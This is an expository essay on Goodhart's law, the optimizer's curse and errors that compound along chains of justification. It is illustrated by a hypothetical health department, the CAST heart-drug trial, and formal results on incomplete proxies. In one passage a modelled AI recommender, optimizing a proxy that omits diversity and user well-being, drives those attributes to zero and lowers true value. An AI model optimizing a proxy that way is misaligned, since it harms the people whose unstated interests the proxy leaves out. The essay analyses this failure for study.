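# Judging goals by uncertain criteria: Goodhart's law and chains of justification

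## Goals, the criteria used to judge them, and proxies

Anyone choosing a goal judges the options by some other criterion. A government may prefer one health policy to another because of its effect on well-being, and a student may choose a degree for the salary it leads to. Such criteria can be mistaken, incomplete or unstable, and searching for the goal that scores best by a faulty criterion can lead to one that nobody should have adopted. Economists call a closely related problem Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone uses it as a target. Philosophers ask what could justify the criteria themselves. Both problems matter to AI research because developers train models to score well by criteria that somebody had to choose.

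### A health department with 100 possible goals

Suppose a health department has to pick one main goal for the next ten years. Its staff have drawn up 100 candidates, such as halving smoking among teenagers, cutting the wait for a hip replacement to six weeks, and reducing falls among people over 75. The department would like to know how many years of healthy life each goal would add, but finding out would take decades. It does have a yearly well-being survey, and in past data, people stayed healthy for longer in districts with higher survey scores. So the analysts predict the survey score that each goal would lead to, and the department adopts the goal with the highest predicted score.

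A *goal*, here, is a state of affairs that an agent could aim to bring about. A *criterion* is a secondary value or standard by which the agent judges a goal or another criterion. The department's criterion for goals is the survey score, and its criterion for trusting the survey is years of healthy life. Together they form a *chain of justification*, in which the department accepts the smoking goal because of the survey, the survey because of healthy life, and healthy life because of whatever it thinks health policy is for.

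The *true value*, written V, is what the department would want to be guided by if it could state it without error. The simplest choice is to let V be years of healthy life, which is enough for much of the reasoning about proxies. But an official who believes that only healthy years matter will eventually meet a case that makes her hesitate, and healthy life then turns out to be one more criterion rather than V itself. (Some philosophers doubt that a single, fixed V exists.) The *proxy*, written U, is the score that the department computes and maximizes in place of V. Here U is the predicted change in the survey score, so it is one step removed from the survey itself. *Optimization pressure* is how hard the department searches for a high U; picking the best of 100 candidates exerts more pressure than picking the best of five.

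Errors can arise in three ways. First, the criterion may be wrong. The survey covers only living people, so a goal that prevents deaths among very frail people could lower the average score by keeping people who report poor well-being in the sample. Even a perfect forecast of the survey would rank that goal too low. Second, the department may misapply a sound criterion, for example because an analyst overestimates what an anti-smoking campaign achieves. Third, the criterion may change. If the survey office rewords a question in year four, or respondents come to expect more before calling themselves "satisfied", the score at the end of the decade will no longer measure what the old data measured. Ordinary checks catch much misapplication but not a wrong criterion, because a careful second analyst who uses the same survey will agree with the first.

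The chain also gives less support than it seems to. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) points out that correlation does not carry over from link to link. Height and coordination both correlate with skill at basketball, yet taller people tend, other things equal, to have worse coordination. Similarly, a survey can correlate with healthy life, and healthy life with V, even though the department can learn little about V from the survey.

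### Means that turn into ends

Philosophers distinguish *final* value (also "intrinsic" or "terminal"), which a thing has for its own sake, from *instrumental* value, which it has because of what it leads to. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a small decision model in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. A person is deciding whether to give penicillin to their sister, who has pneumonia. They assign a utility of 1 to her living and 0 to her dying, and believe she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and 0.3 without it. An action's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability given the action. That is 0.9 for penicillin and 0.3 for no penicillin, so the person gives her the drug.

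Penicillin is not on the list of valued outcomes. The decider values it only because they believe it makes better outcomes more likely. If they came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, they would stop valuing it, even though the outcomes they care about would be the same.

An agent with unlimited computing power would not need instrumental values, which are a shortcut in planning. When almost any way of achieving B leads to C, a planner can aim at B without thinking about C. Yudkowsky calls this a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a simplification that sometimes fails. A person who wants to drive to the shop aims to get into the car, but does not get in by tearing off the door with a steam shovel. The department's survey is a similar shortcut. In the past, whatever raised a district's score usually went along with longer healthy lives. The score is worth pursuing only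 as long as that is also true of new ways of raising it.

Hardly anyone makes this mistake with car doors, but it is easier to make with abstract standards. This is partly because the word "want" covers both means and ends, and partly because, as Yudkowsky suspects, the mind does not store the full history of how it acquired its values. An official who joined after the department validated the survey has only known the score as the thing everyone is trying to raise. Manheim calls the result in organisations *surrogation*, in which managers forget that a measure is an imperfect stand-in and treat it as identical with the aim. He regards vague or incoherent aims as a key cause. The department fits that description rather well, since nobody has managed to write down V, while the survey yields a new number every year.

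One test is to ask whether the department would still want a higher score if it knew that healthy life would fall as a result. If not, the score is still a means. If so, this may be surrogation, but a thing can be a means and an end at once. The University of Hong Kong's teaching page *Intrinsic values* gives the example of a person who wants a dog both for its own sake and for company. The department may have concluded that feeling well counts for something even when it adds no years, and so have learned something about V. Two officials who disagree over the survey may likewise be disagreeing about a fact (whether the score still tracks healthy life) or about a value (whether healthy years matter more than contentment). More data will help only with the question of fact.

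### Goodhart's law, as first stated and as usually repeated

The law is named after Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England on monetary policy from 1968 to 1985. His memoir *Whither Now?* (Goodhart 1997) recounts how it arose. The Bank had asked him whether incomes and interest rates could be used to predict how much money the public would want to hold. His 1970 estimates showed a fairly stable relationship, and the Bank used them as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending. The argument was that if the demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, the Bank could rely on those rates instead of the limits.

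The new regime began in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, a measure that includes interest-bearing bank deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the equation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. Goodhart attributes much of this to the change of regime. Banks were now free to compete, and they offered such high rates on deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. The equation for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main measure, continued to hold. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern in other developed countries, where the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred indicator.

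Goodhart turned the observation into a joke in a footnote to a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography lists that paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*, as the first reference to the law. In its original wording, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) uses wedding rings to explain that this can happen even when the regularity is real. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June, and perhaps births a year or so later. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry and have children without rings.

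Steele sets this beside the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships which depend on the current policy cannot predict the effects of a different one. Lucas's remedy was to build people's likely reactions into the model. Goodhart has since taken a similar approach. In *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study prediction models whose inputs people can manipulate at a cost, and prove that one way of fitting the model resists manipulation when the modeller knows those costs. They also find that standard cross-validation, which tests a model on held-back parts of the training data, fails to detect the problem. The department's evidence for its survey has the same weakness, since all of it dates from years when nobody was choosing goals by the score.

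The best-known version is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) examined the spread of audit in British universities. He also thinks that the social scientist Donald Campbell reached the idea before Goodhart. Campbell was concerned about corruption, because people have more reason to distort a social indicator the more weight it carries in decisions.

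The popular wording of the law is false if taken literally. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, the writer Dan Davies gives the example of a thermostat, which both measures and targets temperature without making temperature a bad measure. The number of smallpox infections likewise remains an excellent measure for a campaign to eliminate smallpox. Davies reads the law as a claim about proxies for states of a complex system that nobody can observe directly, and concludes that one should target the thing one cares about. His reading seems right, but his advice is of limited use to the health department, which turned to the survey because it could not wait to observe the healthy years. Bloom and Nesov keep his distinction in *Goodhart's Law*, an entry on the AI research site Alignment Forum, where they say that a *proxy* for some value fails under optimization pressure.

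### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, building on Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. In the paper's basic model, a regulator cannot act on the true goal (V in the notation above), so it permits only states of the world whose proxy score reaches some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this kind of optimization makes the statistical relationship between the proxy and the true goal collapse.

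Random error alone is enough to produce the *regressional* variant. Suppose the score U equals the true value V plus random error X. States with a very high U tend to have both a high V and a high X, so the true value of the top-scoring state is predictably lower than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. When the health department picks the highest-scoring of its 100 goals, it should expect that goal's lead to come partly from a lucky error in the forecast.

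*Extremal* failure occurs when conditions move outside the range in which the proxy proved reliable. Sometimes the fitted relationship was too simple and left out terms that hardly matter in ordinary conditions but dominate in extreme ones. In other cases the relationship itself changes, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge was built for and the gauge starts to read low. If past survey scores moved by a point or two, the department's old data are no guide to a goal expected to raise scores by twenty points, such as free sedatives on demand.

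In the *causal* variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who alters grades changes the measure without changing what students have learned, and a teacher who drills general test-taking skill weakens the correlation between two tests that used to agree. This can happen even to a regulator who fully understands the relationships. If secure incomes produce both cheerful survey answers and long, healthy lives, raising the answers another way, such as by making clinics brighter, adds no healthy years.

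In the *adversarial* variant, people with other aims may exploit a measure they know the regulator will use, or respond to a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The standard illustration of the second is a story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money. In the health department's case, the agencies that propose goals learn which survey questions carry the most weight and draft their proposals to change the answers to those questions.

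*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category, and that the regressional variant does not resemble what the original law was about. The historical point is fair, and Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match the early discussions. Goodhart's equation failed because banks and borrowers changed their behavior under new rules, not because of random noise. But an agent choosing among goals may need to worry about the regressional variant first, because it requires no opponent, intervention or unusual circumstances.

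### Pursuing a goal badly and choosing a bad goal

Many stock examples of Goodhart's law involve a goal that nobody disputes. Bloom and Nesov repeat the story of a Soviet factory: managers graded it on the number of shoes it made, and it soon made large numbers of tiny ones. The country needed shoes, so the goal was good, but the grading let the factory miss it.

Suppose the health department adopts the goal of halving teenage smoking. If it counts smokers by asking pupils in class, and schools let pupils know which answer is welcome, reported smoking might halve while real smoking stays the same. A better count would expose this failure. Now suppose that real smoking does halve and every figure is accurate, but the goal ranked first among the 100 only because of a quirk in the survey, and preventing falls would have added twice as many healthy years. No progress report on smoking will reveal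 this mistake, because such a report only compares results with the goal. Executing the goal well won't help either, since the department will just get more of the wrong thing. To fix the mistake, it has to start with the survey, or with the reasons for trusting it.

Uncertain criteria lead to this second kind of failure, which the classic statements of the law hardly address. Manheim observes that Goodhart and Campbell both assumed the goal was coherent and understood, and he lists cases where it is neither. Committee members may want incompatible things. Schools are supposed to produce satisfied adults, employable workers, curious minds and informed citizens. These aims often conflict and take decades to assess, so administrators fall back on grades and completion rates, which correlate poorly with any of them. Manheim recommends structured discussion and a compromise that everyone finds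 acceptable, and he warns that a measure built on incompatible goals is often worse than no measure. This is sensible advice for a committee whose members can talk to one another, but they will still need a criterion for telling a good compromise from a bad one, and that criterion can be wrong in all the ways the survey can.

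## How errors in criteria add up along a chain of justification

Each criterion the health department adds to its chain gives it something to check the others against, but is also another possible source of error. How much worse a longer chain is depends largely on how the errors are related. The easiest case to analyse has one criterion and purely random errors.

### Why the top-scoring option disappoints

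Suppose the department's forecasts are unbiased. The analysts may overrate or underrate any particular goal, but if they could repeat the forecast many times, their errors would average zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the goal the department picks will still usually do worse than forecast. They call this the optimizer's curse. As in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, part of the top score's lead comes from luck, even though no single estimate is biased.

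In their basic example, three options all have a true value of exactly zero, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who takes it at face value overestimates the option's value by 0.85 on average. This overestimate grows with the number of options, from 0.56 for two to 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten, according to a table that Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces from the paper. For 100 options it is about 2.5 (own calculation).

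The disappointment is the chosen option's estimate minus its true value. No option is truly better than the best one, so the disappointment is at least as large as the chosen option's estimate minus the best option's true value. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so that difference is at least as large as the best option's estimate minus its own true value. This last quantity averages zero when estimates are unbiased, so the disappointment must average zero or more.

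The average disappointment is largest when all options are equally valuable, and it shrinks when their true values differ. With true values of −1, 0 and +1 and the same errors, it falls to 0.54, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure after a reader found a mistake in their simulation. Differences between options therefore reduce disappointment less than they first reported.

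The department may have chosen well even if the result is disappointing. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, stresses that the mistake is the inflated expectation. If all 100 forecasts are equally reliable, and the analysts had no prior information that distinguished the goals, the goal with the highest forecast is still the best bet.

The option with the highest forecast may not be the best choice when some forecasts are much noisier than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example with five actions worth $10 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $2, and five worth −$20 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $100. One of the five bad actions will have the highest estimate about nine times in ten (own calculation). Similarly, a novel health policy about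 which little is known is more likely than a familiar one to get an extreme forecast, and so more likely to rank first.

Uneven effort can also distort the ranking. The Columbia post deals with decisions that contain further decisions, where using the highest estimate at each inner choice inflates the estimated value of the whole. Suppose one team drafts ten delivery plans for its goal and submits the highest forecast, while another team does the same with two. If all twelve plans are equally good and equally hard to forecast, the first team's forecast will be higher on average by about one standard deviation of the forecast error (1.54 versus 0.56).

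### Correcting the score, and what the correction assumes

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as a noisy reading and combine it with a *prior*, meaning what one would have believed about the option before seeing the score. The arithmetic is short if true values and errors are both normally distributed. Let m be the average true gain from goals of this kind, τ² the variance of true gains around that average, and σ² the variance of the forecast error. The corrected estimate for a goal with forecast U is then

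m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (U − m).

The fraction in square brackets lies between 0 and 1, so the correction pulls every forecast toward m, and it pulls noisier forecasts more strongly. If m = 0 and τ = 1, a forecast gain of 3 with an error standard deviation of 1 shrinks to 1.5, and a forecast gain of 4 with an error standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.8 (own calculation). The department should therefore prefer the goal with the lower forecast.

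Picking the highest corrected estimate introduces no new bias if the prior and the error variance are right. An unbiased forecast is right on average across repeated forecasts of the same goal, whereas a corrected estimate is right on average across all goals with the same forecasts, and the department knows those forecasts when it chooses. This answers a reader who objects, in a comment on the online explainer *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, that correcting the forecasts only produces a new batch of estimates, from which the department will again pick the highest.

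If the assumptions are wrong, the objection succeeds. Suppose the department believes that its forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 when the real figure is 2, with m = 0 and τ = 1 as before. The goal with the highest forecast out of 100 will have a forecast of about 5.6. The department will shrink this to 2.8 and expect that gain, but the true gain will average only 1.1 (own calculation).

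The Bayesian remedy needs probability distributions, and Ben-Haim asks where to get them. Arbital argues, more pessimistically, that a search over a very wide range of options will tend to find whatever flaws the prior and the variance estimates contain, just as it would find flaws in an agent's rule for estimating its own objective. The department could take its prior from the record of earlier health policies. But if it judged those policies by the same survey, the prior will contain the survey's faults, and shrinking estimates toward the prior will not remove them.

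Ben-Haim explores an approach that needs no probabilities. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable outcome and picks the option that would still reach it under the largest error. An option's tolerance for error is its estimate minus the minimum, divided by a rough scale of the error. The two goals above have forecasts of 3 and 4 and error scales of 1 and 2. If the minimum is 1, the goal forecast at 3 tolerates more error (2 against 1.5). If the minimum is 2.5, the other goal does (0.75 against 0.5). So the ranking depends on the minimum, and the department needs some criterion for setting it.

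### Several criteria in a row

The department's chain runs from the forecast to the actual change in the survey score, then to years of healthy life, and then to the true value V. One way to measure the strength of a link is the correlation between its two ends across all the goals the department might consider. A correlation of 1 means the two ends rise together in a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

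Suppose that all these quantities are jointly normal and that each link adds its own error, independent of the earlier ones. Anyone who knew the actual change in the survey score would then learn nothing more about healthy life from the forecast, a property called *conditional independence*. Under these assumptions, the correlation between the two ends of the chain is the product of the correlations across its links.

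This follows from the formula for partial correlation. If two neighboring links have correlations r1 and r2 and the end-to-end correlation is r13, the correlation that remains between the ends after controlling for the middle variable is (r13 − r1·r2) / √((1 − r1²)(1 − r2²)). Conditional independence makes this zero, so r13 must equal r1·r2. *Optimization-based Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding using Partial Correlations* (2023) uses the same step to calculate how strongly an unmeasured variable could distort a causal estimate.

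If the department picks the best of 100 goals, that goal's score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Its expected true gain, also in standard deviations, is 2.5 multiplied by the end-to-end correlation. The results below assume a correlation of 0.8 per link (own calculations).

| Links in the chain | End-to-end correlation | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
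| 2 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.8 |

A correlation of 0.8 is high in social policy, yet five such links remove two thirds of the apparent gain. A department that compared only five goals, using a criterion one link from V, could expect a gain of 0.9, which is more than it could expect from the top-scoring of 100 goals on a criterion five links away. The risk that the top-scoring of 100 goals is worse than average also rises, from well under 1% with one link to roughly 20% with five (own calculations).

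Misjudging the links adds further error. If the department believes that each correlation is 0.9 when it is really 0.8, it will overestimate the gain by about 13% with one link and by 80% with five (own calculation). The department may also overlook a link. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who assumes that a measure relates directly to the goal when something in between adds noise. Similarly, a department that says "the survey tracks healthy life" may forget that it ranked the goals by a forecast of the survey.

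Long chains remain a problem even when the variables are not normal. The *maximal correlation* of two variables is the highest correlation obtainable by transforming each of them in any way. *On the maximal correlation of some stochastic processes* (2024) proves that, under conditional independence, the maximal correlation between the two ends of a chain is no greater than the product of the maximal correlations along it. No rescaling of the forecast can therefore recover information about V that an earlier link lost.

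Still, this failure is mild. Arbital credits Garrabrant with observing that, when two variables are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the highest value of one is still the best way to get a high value of the other. Under those conditions, a long chain gives the department a weak reason for its choice, but not a harmful one. That can change if the errors are heavy-tailed or related to one another, or if features are omitted.

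### Two good links can make a bad chain

The multiplication rule fails when the forecast carries information about healthy life that the survey does not capture. For example, a goal might raise survey scores but also shorten lives in some other way. The forecast may predict survey scores well, and survey scores may have tracked healthy life well in past data, yet healthy life could still fall as the forecast rises.

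How far apart can the ends drift? Castro Sotos, Vanhoof and colleagues (2009), in *The Transitivity Misconception of Pearson’s Correlation Coefficient*, give the limits, which they take from a 2001 paper by Langford, Schwertman and Owens. For links with correlations r1 and r2, the end-to-end correlation can be as low as

r1·r2 − √((1 − r1²)(1 − r2²)),

and as high as the same expression with a plus sign. Two links of 0.6 give 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 at the bottom and 1 at the top. A department that knew only that its forecast correlated 0.6 with the survey, and the survey 0.6 with healthy life, could not rule out that higher forecasts went with shorter healthy lives.

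Two positive correlations in a chain guarantee a positive correlation between its ends only if r1² + r2² is greater than 1. If the two are equal, each must be above 0.707. Castro Sotos and colleagues note that a correlation of 0.5 counts as large by the usual standards in psychology, so the guarantee seldom applies. In film data they report, newer films were longer (0.51) and longer films had higher ratings (0.32), but newer films had lower ratings (−0.15).

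Longer chains need even stronger links to guarantee a positive correlation between their ends. If each variable is pictured as an arrow, the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Two such links can add up to at most 74 degrees, so the end-to-end correlation is at least 0.28. Three can reach 111 degrees, and since correlations are negative beyond 90 degrees, the end-to-end correlation can be as low as −0.35. Five links of 0.8 are compatible with an almost perfect negative correlation. Each of the five would have to exceed about 0.95 to guarantee even a slightly positive one (own calculations).

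These are worst cases. *When is correlation transitive?* proves that for "generic" variables, roughly those drawn at random with no direction favored, the end-to-end correlation averages r1·r2, so the product is a sensible guess if we know only the two correlations. But the candidates in a search for goals are often far from random. People design policies and drugs to move the middle variable, and a design that moves it strongly may well have other effects.

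A chain can reverse even when conditional independence holds, if the variables are not normally distributed. *Qualitative evaluation of associations by the transitivity of the association signs* (Jiang, Ding and Geng, 2014) gives a numerical example that fits the health department quite well. Suppose districts score 0, 1 or 2 on the survey, and people live long and healthy lives in 90% of the districts that score 2 but in only 10% of the others. Without a certain policy, 60% of districts score 0 and 40% score 2, for an average of 0.8. With the policy, every district scores 1, so the average rises, but the share of districts with long and healthy lives falls from 42% to 10%.

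Nothing in this example bypasses the survey, and a higher score never goes with worse health. The reversal arises because the first link concerns the average score, while health depends on how many districts reach the top score. Jiang and colleagues show that this reversal cannot happen if the scores follow a normal distribution, or another from the same broad family, both with and without the policy, and higher scores never go with worse health. An analyst can check the first condition by looking at the spread of scores as well as the average.

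### A trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats

Jiang and colleagues open their paper with a question from cardiology: if an irregular heartbeat is associated with sudden death, and a drug corrects irregular heartbeats, can we conclude that the drug prevents sudden death? Many doctors in the 1970s and 1980s acted as if we could.

Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that extra beats in the heart's lower chambers are a risk factor for death after a heart attack. It was plausible that the beats themselves contributed to these deaths, because an extra beat comes before the chamber has filled, so the heart pumps too little blood, and such beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that is often fatal. Drugs could reliably suppress the extra beats, but according to Wiki Journal Club, studies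 of whether this saved lives were too small to settle the matter. Doctors prescribed the drugs anyway, and suppressing extra beats became the criterion for a good treatment.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that criterion. Veeva's trial-registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, records that 27 clinical centers began enrolling patients in June 1987. The patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Each patient first tried the drugs openly, and only those for whom a drug suppressed most of the extra beats entered the randomized stage. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* puts the required suppression at 80–90%. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which they were getting. This design made the first link, from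 drug to fewer extra beats, about as strong as it could be.

In April 1989 the investigators stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. The final figures cover 1,498 patients followed for an average of ten months. The breakdown by cause comes from the abstract of the 1991 report, which appears in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*.

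| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

That is 8.3% of the patients on a drug against 3.5% on placebo, or nearly five extra deaths for every 100 people treated. The drugs increased deaths from arrhythmia, which they were supposed to prevent. The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine, but the investigators stopped that part early too, in 1991, because of excess deaths.

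The 1991 report could not explain the extra deaths. The extra beats may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart. Suppressing them would then have done little good, as in the causal variant of Goodhart's law. But a useless treatment would have left the two groups with similar death rates, so the drugs must also have done harm, presumably in some way that the count of extra beats did not capture. Conditional independence failed, so both links could be sound even though the chain as a whole led to the wrong conclusion.

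Closer monitoring by the usual methods might not have exposed the problem. Nonfatal complications, including new rhythm disturbances, fainting and heart failure, were equally common in the two groups. A doctor following patients on flecainide would have seen fewer extra beats and no obvious excess of side effects. Exposing the problem required a comparison that skipped the middle of the chain and counted deaths directly. Cardiologists could do this within two years because death was fairly common among these patients. The health department would have to wait decades for an equivalent comparison, though it could check death rates in a pilot scheme.

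*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* contrasts two accounts of the lesson of this case, and the inference from fewer extra beats to fewer deaths fails on both. The usual account, which the paper takes from Howick, is that doctors should trust statistical evidence over reasoning about mechanisms. Holman replies that drug companies' money had distorted the evidence, so the case cannot settle which kind of evidence is better. If he is right, the failure was adversarial as well as causal, because companies with a financial interest in the criterion influenced how doctors judged it.

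The trial's result has since become a link in other chains of justification. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the finding from patients who had survived a heart attack to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence. The review may or may not be right about those patients, but the inference it criticizes is a familiar one. Doctors assumed that flecainide would harm one group because it had harmed another that was similar in some respects.

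### Criteria side by side

Instead of adding criteria in a row, the department could judge each goal by several at once and average the scores. Let each of k criteria equal the true value plus an error with variance σ², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two criteria. The variance of the error in the average is then

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/k).

If the errors are independent, r is zero and averaging ten criteria cuts the error variance to 0.1σ². If r = 0.3, averaging ten criteria cuts it only to 0.37σ², about as much as three independent ones would. Ten more reduce it to 0.335σ², and no number of criteria brings it below 0.3σ², because averaging doesn't reduce the part of the error that the criteria share (own calculations).

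Even so, the arrangement matters a lot. If the department again picks the best of 100 goals, but judges them by the average of five criteria that each correlate 0.8 with V, the expected true gain is about 2.4 with independent errors and 2.2 with r = 0.3. The earlier chain of five links of the same strength gave 0.8 (own calculations). The comparison favours the average a little because it assumes that each criterion bears directly on V, and such criteria are hard to find.

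Smith and Winkler point out that errors common to all the *options* reduce disappointment. In one example, several plans for developing an oil field rely on the same estimate of the oil in the ground. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, and picking the highest-scoring one doesn't add to the overestimate. Similarly, a growth forecast that inflated the scores of all 100 of the health department's goals equally would not change their ranking. An error common to all the *criteria* is more dangerous because it can favor the same goal on every criterion.

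Suppose the department adds four measures to its well-being survey: sick days, visits to the doctor, reported pain, and the share of people who can climb a flight of stairs. All five measures cover only living people. A goal that keeps very frail people alive could look bad on all of them, and the officials may take this agreement as confirmation that the goal is bad. Comparing the measures won't show whether they share a fault, since they would also agree if they all tracked V. A measure with different faults would help more than a sixth of the same kind. A register of deaths is a crude measure of health, but it includes the people the survey leaves out.

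Criteria that look separate may also depend on a common link further up the chain. Suppose the department accepted all five measures because each predicts years of healthy life, and healthy life itself correlates 0.8 with V. If the measures carry no other information about V, their average could correlate at most 0.8 with V, even if it predicted healthy life without error. Choosing the best of 100 goals by that average would bring an expected gain of at most 2.0 (own calculation). To do better, the department would need evidence about V that does not come through healthy life.

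## When pursuing an imperfect criterion makes things worse

The disappointment caused by the optimizer's curse does no harm in itself. Suppose the health department's top-scoring goal is forecast to add 50,000 healthy years but adds only 20,000. People are still better off than if the department had done nothing. If another goal on the list would have added 30,000, people have 10,000 fewer healthy years because the department chose by the survey. If pursuing the chosen goal shortens lives overall, as the heart drugs did, doing nothing would have been better.

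*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, calls the missed opportunity *ideal proxy loss*, which is the value of the best achievable state minus the value of the state reached by maximizing the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is the value of the status quo minus the value of that same state, and maximizing the proxy does harm when this loss is positive. The ideal loss is also the upper limit on the value of better measurement. If the department could find out V and maximize it directly, it should be willing to give up any amount of value less than the ideal loss to do so.

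Researchers have proposed three explanations of how pursuing an imperfect criterion does harm: the criterion omits something that matters, its errors are occasionally enormous, or it carries too little information about V.

### A criterion that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can describe only some of them to a robot. True value V rises with every attribute, while the proxy U depends only on the described attributes and rises with each of them. Each attribute uses limited resources, so only some combinations are possible. Each also has a lowest possible level. The robot changes the world step by step until U is as high as it can go.

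Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. V is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. V is highest, at 20, when each of the four is 5. Now suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The robot ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a V of 14.1. If the platform began with 2 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, its V was 16, so optimizing the proxy lowered V (own calculations).

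Their first theorem is that if the process settles on some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If community well-being were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, which would free resources without changing U. Spending those resources on ad revenue would raise U, so the original state did not maximize U.

The argument assumes that cutting an attribute the criterion omits always frees resources for one it lists. That assumption is false if the omitted attribute helps produce the listed one. For instance, miserable users may leave the platform, which reduces ad revenue. A criterion can therefore protect some of what it omits, but only to the extent that the listed attributes depend on it.

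An attribute can reach its minimum without causing a disaster, so the second theorem uses a condition called *compactness* to establish when V must fall. For every number u, the set of feasible states with V at least u, ignoring the attributes' minimums, must include its boundary and must not extend forever in any direction. Roughly, this means that trading one attribute for another indefinitely must eventually push V below u.

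Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any incomplete proxy can make V arbitrarily low if and only if compactness holds. More exactly, for any level u, any such proxy and any omitted attribute, optimization eventually brings V down to u or below, provided that the attribute can fall low enough. Compactness guarantees that, among the feasible states where V is at least u, one has the highest U. From that state, the robot can reduce the omitted attribute further and increase one that the proxy includes, which raises U above its value in any state where V is at least u. A robot that keeps raising U must therefore end up in states where V is below u.

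### Why compactness is the wrong test

Neth accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain harm. In his example, the world has two features, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and limited resources require that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best state has x = y ≈ 3.32, where V is about 6.64. If the proxy is x alone, maximizing it drives y to 0. Since 2^0 is 1, this leaves 2^x ≤ 19, so x and V both end at about 4.25.

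Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), worth 6. Since 8 + 8 is only 16, some resources are unused. If the optimizer uses those first, x rises to 3.58 while y stays at 3, and V climbs to 6.58. After that, every gain in x requires a larger loss in y, and V falls to 4.25. If the world starts at (2, 2), worth 4, x can rise to 4 before y has to fall. V peaks at 6 and then falls to 4.25 (own calculations). The final state is the same, but V is 1.75 lower than at the first starting point and 0.25 higher than at the second.

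Compactness does not guarantee harm. It holds in this example, but optimizing from (2, 2) does no harm because the lower limit on beauty prevents it. If beauty could fall to −1, V would end at about 3.3, which is worse than either starting point (own calculation). The second theorem guarantees harm only where such limits are low enough, and in a real case they may not be.

Compactness is also too strong. It excludes every V that has a lower limit, but whether a proxy does harm should not depend on whether there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose V can never go below zero. Then every feasible state is worth at least zero, and the set of feasible states is unbounded because some attribute can always be lowered further. Neth gives an example by applying an S-shaped function to x + y, which maps all numbers into the range from 0 to 1 and keeps their order. States rank as before, and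 maximizing x does the same kind of damage, but compactness fails.

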